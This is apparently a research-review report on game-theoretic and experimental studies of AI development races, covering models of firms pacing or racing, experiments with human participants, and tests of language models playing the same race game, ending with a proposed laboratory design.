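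The discount rate measures how much less a firm values later profits than present ones. It does not affect the values in the table, but it matters if the risk keeps growing as capability moves further ahead of safety, because the worst danger then comes late in the race. A patient firm gives that danger more weight, so it has more reason to pace.

Pacing is also harder to start late. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader would have to wait a long time, exposed to danger and losing growth. It may then prefer to race forever, even under the strategy that would have led to pacing from a safer starting point.

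Reducing the danger of being ahead of safety can make a disaster more likely here too. At g = 0.5, firms facing a risk of 0.6 can pace and avoid a disaster. If a technical improvement lowers the risk to 0.4, pacing is no longer sustainable, and if both firms then race forever, a disaster is certain eventually (calculated for this report). Faster safety progress, by contrast, makes firms more willing to hold back.

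Enmity is not a fixed number in this model. If a disaster is worth 0 and one compares the two firms' current profits, a leader with a gap of Δ has

e = 1 − exp(−(α + β)Δ)

so enmity grows with the gap and with both α and β. The two rates do not have the same effect on the race, however. A larger α makes racing more attractive. A larger β, which means that a rival's progress does more harm, lowers the risk needed for pacing and leaves the other threshold unchanged. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and a risk of 0.3, the firms cannot sustain pacing if β is 1 but can if it is 1.5 (derived for this report). A firm that suffers more from its rival's progress also gains more when the rival slows down. This can happen only because the firms respond to each other, which teams in the 2013 model cannot do.

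### Finding out too late

Restraint is harder to sustain in this model when progress stays hidden until deployment. If the delay is fixed, a firm that races in secret gains a lead of (1 − g) times the delay. Between the two thresholds, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

In the first row of the table, the discount rate is 3 and the risk is constant at 0.75. With these values, the longest tolerable delay is 0.27 units of time (calculated for this report). In that time, a racing firm would raise its profits by about 70% if its rival stood still. The longest tolerable delay falls to zero as the risk drops towards 0.5, where the firms are indifferent between pacing and racing. When the risk is above the upper threshold, the delay does not matter, because each firm would keep pace with safety even if its rival raced.

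The two economists suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. In their model, this would work only if the evaluators told the rival about a firm's progress.

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that can stop but never start again. They find that if firms are slow to learn of a rival's decision, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival finding out in time to follow. More precise monitoring removes these equilibria, but each firm would then like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

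The outcome also depends on trust, meaning a firm's belief that its rival is rational. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are in fact rational. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. The probability that they do is proportional to the square of the chance that a rival is irrational, so halving that chance makes endless racing roughly four times less likely.

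## How people and language models behave in experimental races

The predictions in the earlier sections assume that competitors work out their best choice. Two experiments published in 2026 put people, and then language models, into a simple AI race. The game comes from an older model in which players calculate nothing and simply copy whoever earns most.

### A race among imitators

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race of W steps between two developers, who work either safely or unsafely in each round. Safe work has a cost and advances a developer by one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and advances it by s steps, where s is above 1. The developers share a small income each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize, B. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out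 all its earnings, and one that works unsafely half the time has half that probability. If outsiders discover a developer's unsafe work, it earns nothing in that round.

One hundred virtual players run such races in pairs. Each player always works safely, always works unsafely, or starts safely and then copies its opponent's last move. Occasionally, a player compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other player earns, the more likely the first is to adopt its strategy. Strategies that earn more therefore spread. This approach is called evolutionary game theory.

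In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. If we ignore that income and count in units of B/(2W), half the prize spread over the race, the average earnings per round are

two safe developers: 1 each

two unsafe developers: s(1 − p) each

one of each: 2s(1 − p) for the unsafe one, 0 for the safe one

Two unsafe developers gain from speed because they reach the prize sooner. Both would do better if they both played safe when 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s. But safe play spreads only if it earns more than unsafe play in a population split evenly between the two, which requires 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

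When s is 1.5, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would earn more if all played safe, yet unsafe play takes over. By the definitions in the section on racing and pausing, the race is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67% and a trust dilemma above that (calculated for this report). Between 67% and 78%, imitators therefore end up racing in a trust dilemma that players with enough confidence in each other could resolve.

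In a long race, the prize is so distant that income per round determines which strategies succeed. Safe and conditionally safe players then prevail unless setbacks and the discovery of unsafe play are both unlikely. Han and colleagues find some cases in which players are more careful than is good for them, and conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking. But they measure welfare by the players' average payoff, and in their model a setback can at most cancel a player's earnings, so the advice does not carry over to accidents that hurt people outside the race.

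With more developers, unsafe play prevails under a wider range of conditions even though it is against everyone's interest, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which then takes the prize. Who competes with whom also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) let players compete only with their neighbours in a network. Arranging the players in a regular grid changed the results little, but unsafe play became much rarer in networks where a few players had very many connections. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few firms.

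### The race with human players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran a version of this race with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each participant played one race against one other person, and both acted as technology companies.

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. A safe choice advanced a company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. An unsafe choice also immediately earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe choice. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared them. The winner could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of this was the share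 of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Average earnings for companies that never change their choice are as follows (the table applies the paper's formulas):

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
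| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, private and common interest do not conflict, since two reckless companies earn slightly more than two careful ones. At 60% and 90%, the table describes a trust dilemma. But participants could also mix safe and unsafe steps, and a single unsafe step wins against a rival that is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that step carries a 10% risk and raises expected earnings from 59 points to 99 (calculated for this report). Repeated rounds thus bring back the option of cutting safety slightly, which a strict choice between racing and pausing rules out.

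Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected more safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play. But participants chose the unsafe option 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

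The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. It chose unsafe more often, 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that control for participants' backgrounds and the course of the race. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, and the researchers ran the groups months apart, so it is unclear how much of the extra unsafe play is due to the lower risk.

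### Does falling behind drive unsafe choices?

The paper's title comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. This analysis uses 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards to estimate how the odds of an unsafe choice depend on the previous round.

The clearest pattern is that participants were more likely to choose unsafe if their opponent had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For someone who had just chosen safe and would otherwise choose unsafe half the time, this raises the chance to about 65% (calculated for this report). A separate model, of the type the researchers had registered, allows each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe play. In that model, the effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent imitation may reflect pairs in which both participants tended to choose unsafe throughout.

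The evidence on falling behind is weaker. A lead went with fewer unsafe choices (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), but the result stops being significant if the analysis leaves out participants' first-round choices (−0.238, p = 0.113). It also applies only after a round in which both players chose safe. Adding up the paper's coefficients gives the effect of one step of lead in the other situations (calculated for this report):

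| Choices in the previous round | Main regression | Model of the registered type |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Only the rival unsafe | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| Only the participant unsafe | +0.17 | +0.06 |
| Both unsafe | +0.21 | +0.30 |

A negative number means that the player who is behind takes more risks, as claimed in the paper's title. After both players chose unsafe, the sign is positive in both models, so the player who was ahead took more risks in those rounds. Rounds after both players chose safe were also a minority, because participants chose unsafe 58% of the time. However, the paper reports that, in the raw frequencies, participants who were behind chose unsafe more often than those who were ahead.

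Another difficulty is that participants' positions in the race depended on their own earlier choices. Both companies had the same two speeds, so the leader was always the one that had made more unsafe choices. Position therefore partly reflects a participant's character, and only a head start assigned at random could isolate the effect of being behind. Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causes, although the word "drives" in their title suggests causation.

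I think the results show only that people responded to unsafe play with unsafe play, and that after a round without any, those who were behind were somewhat more likely to start it. The first result is more relevant to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms respond to each other, than to the 2013 model, in which teams cannot. The second resembles the behavior in Stafford and colleagues' model, in which the laggard gambles.

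### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the two-player game to seven language models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Copies of each model played against one another, and the researchers compared the resulting 60 individual records per model with 340 human records. Domingos and Han co-wrote this paper too, so the two experiments are not independent.

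Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Responses to risk varied just as much. The table gives the share of unsafe choices at each maximum risk, to the nearest percentage point. The human figures cover the second round onwards. The last row gives the predictions of an evolutionary model of the experiment, which adds a strategy that starts unsafely and then copies the opponent.

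| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither the people nor the five language models in the table show anything close to the sudden switch to safety at 90%. Domingos and Han could fit the human data only by assuming that players barely favour better-paid strategies and often change strategy at random. Claude Opus 5, which the table omits because the study gives no such breakdown for it, does switch sharply. It chose unsafe in nearly every decision at low risk and almost never at high risk. This is also roughly the most profitable policy for two identical players, according to a calculation made for this report, but the match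 does not show that the model worked it out.

GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as the human average, but its behaviour differs. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven typical patterns, people showed all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's records fell into two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk.

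Instructions also strongly affected the models' choices. Telling a model to act as an executive with the greatest appetite for risk, instead of the least, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a company used such models to study competition, its results would therefore partly reflect the attitude it had written into the prompt.

Language models may also fail to follow the game at times. In a comprehension test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. In a further test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and varied the story used to describe the race. The story affected behaviour when P meant safe but not when Q did, although the game was the same.

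### Races with three to five models

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five copies of the two OpenAI models. Neither model chose the unsafe option steadily more often as the group grew. GPT-5-nano chose it 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time.

GPT-5.4-nano's 84% with three players is well above its average of about 55% with two. The difference is consistent with the predicted effect of competition, but the return on safe work also changes with the number of players, because the companies share the same small income per round however many there are. If all companies work safely, each earns 1 point per round with two players, nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five (calculated for this report). A test of group size alone would hold that return constant.

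A player's position in the race had no consistent effect either. Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. When told to be a risk-seeker, it chose unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suspect the reversal occurs because players who habitually play unsafe are the ones who reach the lead, which also complicates the human results.

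### What the experiments left fixed

Neither experiment tests the two results from 2013. The human participants could always see their opponent's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, and the language models received the state of the race before each move. No group had less information than another. Every company could also choose between the same two speeds, so there was no hidden ability to learn about.

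Enmity did not vary either. Pham and colleagues describe two alternative instructions, one telling a model that rival firms do better through mutual restraint and the other that they gain only at each other's expense. These instructions come closest to changing enmity in either experiment, but the paper reports no results for them. They would also change what a model assumes about the contest without changing the contest's payoffs.

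The experimental race differs most from the theory in who bears the risk. In the 2013 model, everyone loses everything in a disaster. In the experimental race, a disaster strikes only the winner, or both players after a tie, and a loser keeps its income whatever happens to its rival. The loser therefore gains nothing from the winner's caution, which is true in the 2013 model only when enmity is 1.

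Being in second place can even protect a company. Suppose one company always chooses unsafe, while its rival chooses safe once and then copies the first company, staying half a step behind. With a maximum risk of 90%, the company in front can expect 11.8 points and the one behind 16.6 (calculated for this report). In a race towards a shared catastrophe, finishing second would not protect a company from the danger.

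The prediction that rivals cut safety when the race is close also remains untested. It depends on the size of the gap, regardless of who is ahead, but the regressions measure the effect of a participant's own lead. Safety could therefore differ greatly between a level race and one with a large gap without these regressions showing it.

### Laboratory contests that come closer

Economists have varied information and enmity in contests that involve no safety choice. *An experimental study of bidding in contests of incomplete information* (Brookins and Ryvkin, 2014) comes closest to the AI race models in how it varies information. Participants bid for a prize, and some could bid more cheaply than others, much as a capable laboratory can make progress at lower cost. In some groups everyone knew everyone's costs, and in others costs were private, which corresponds to the public and private cases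 of the 2013 model. The theory predicts that information affects bids differently with two players than with four, and the results only partly agreed.

Other experiments are less closely related to AI races. In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista had two players move in turn, with each player's valuation of the prize either known or private. Participants followed simple rules of thumb more closely than the equilibrium. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) varies what players learn about a rival's first bid before making their second, so it concerns knowledge of a rival's behaviour rather than its ability.

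The closest counterpart to enmity is an experiment in which the winner's prize also helps or harms some of the losers. In *Contests with Network Externalities*, Boosey and Brown predict that people compete harder when a rival's victory would hurt them, and the laboratory results support this. In *Contests with network-based externalities*, they also report that participants invested considerably more than the equilibrium amount, perhaps because some enjoy winning for its own sake.

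This gives some support to the first result of the 2013 model, but spending money is not quite like giving up safety. Losers in these contests forfeit what they spent, so a weak player has a reason to spend less. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a team that cuts its precautions and then loses the AI race is no worse off for the cut, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks.

### A direct test

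Researchers could run the 2013 model as a laboratory experiment almost as written. The design and its predictions are this report's own. A computer draws capabilities for two participants, with μ = 1, and each chooses a safety level. If the winner's AI causes no disaster, the winner receives 100 points and the loser receives 100 × (1 − e). If it causes a disaster, both receive nothing. Participants face a new opponent each round, so they cannot reward or punish one another.

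Six groups would cover both results. Half would play with an enmity of 0.5 and half with an enmity of 1, which means changing only what the loser receives. Within each half, one group would choose before seeing any capability, one would see only its own, and one would see both. The formulas from the earlier sections predict:

| What participants see | Prediction at e = 0.5 | Prediction at e = 1 |
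|---|---|---|
| No capability | Safety level of 1 | Safety level of 0.5 |
| Their own capability | 0.67 of safety per point of capability | 0.5 per point of capability |
| Both capabilities | Leader takes 2 per point of lead, up to 1 | Leader takes 1 per point of lead |

At an enmity of 1, the game with private information has the same structure as a sealed-bid auction. A team's capability corresponds to what the prize is worth to a bidder, its score to the bid, and its safety level to the profit the bidder keeps after winning. A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, just as one of two bidders would offer half of what the prize is worth to them. Experimental economists have run such auctions for decades, so the procedure for testing this game would be familiar to them.

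The number of races an experiment needs depends on which claim it tests. At an enmity of 0.5, public information should be safer than private information by 14 percentage points. If participants followed the theory exactly, about 60 races in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If capabilities are drawn from 0 to 2 instead, private information should be safer, but by only 4 points, and the test would need more than 700 races in each group. Real participants are less consistent than the theory assumes, so both numbers are minimums. Both also assume that researchers compare the safety levels the winners chose, since counting disasters would add random variation.

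Any pleasure in winning would push enmity above the level the experimenter sets. Payments of 100, 50 and 0 are meant to produce an enmity of 0.5, but for someone who values a successful win at an extra 20 points, enmity is 70/120, or 0.58. Two such participants with no information would choose a safety level of 0.86, which carries a 14% risk of disaster, whereas the theory predicts no risk at an enmity of 0.5. Experimenters can check for this effect in the group that sees only its own capabilities. If its members typically choose 0.6 of safety per point of capability, they are playing as if their enmity were 0.67 rather than the intended 0.5.
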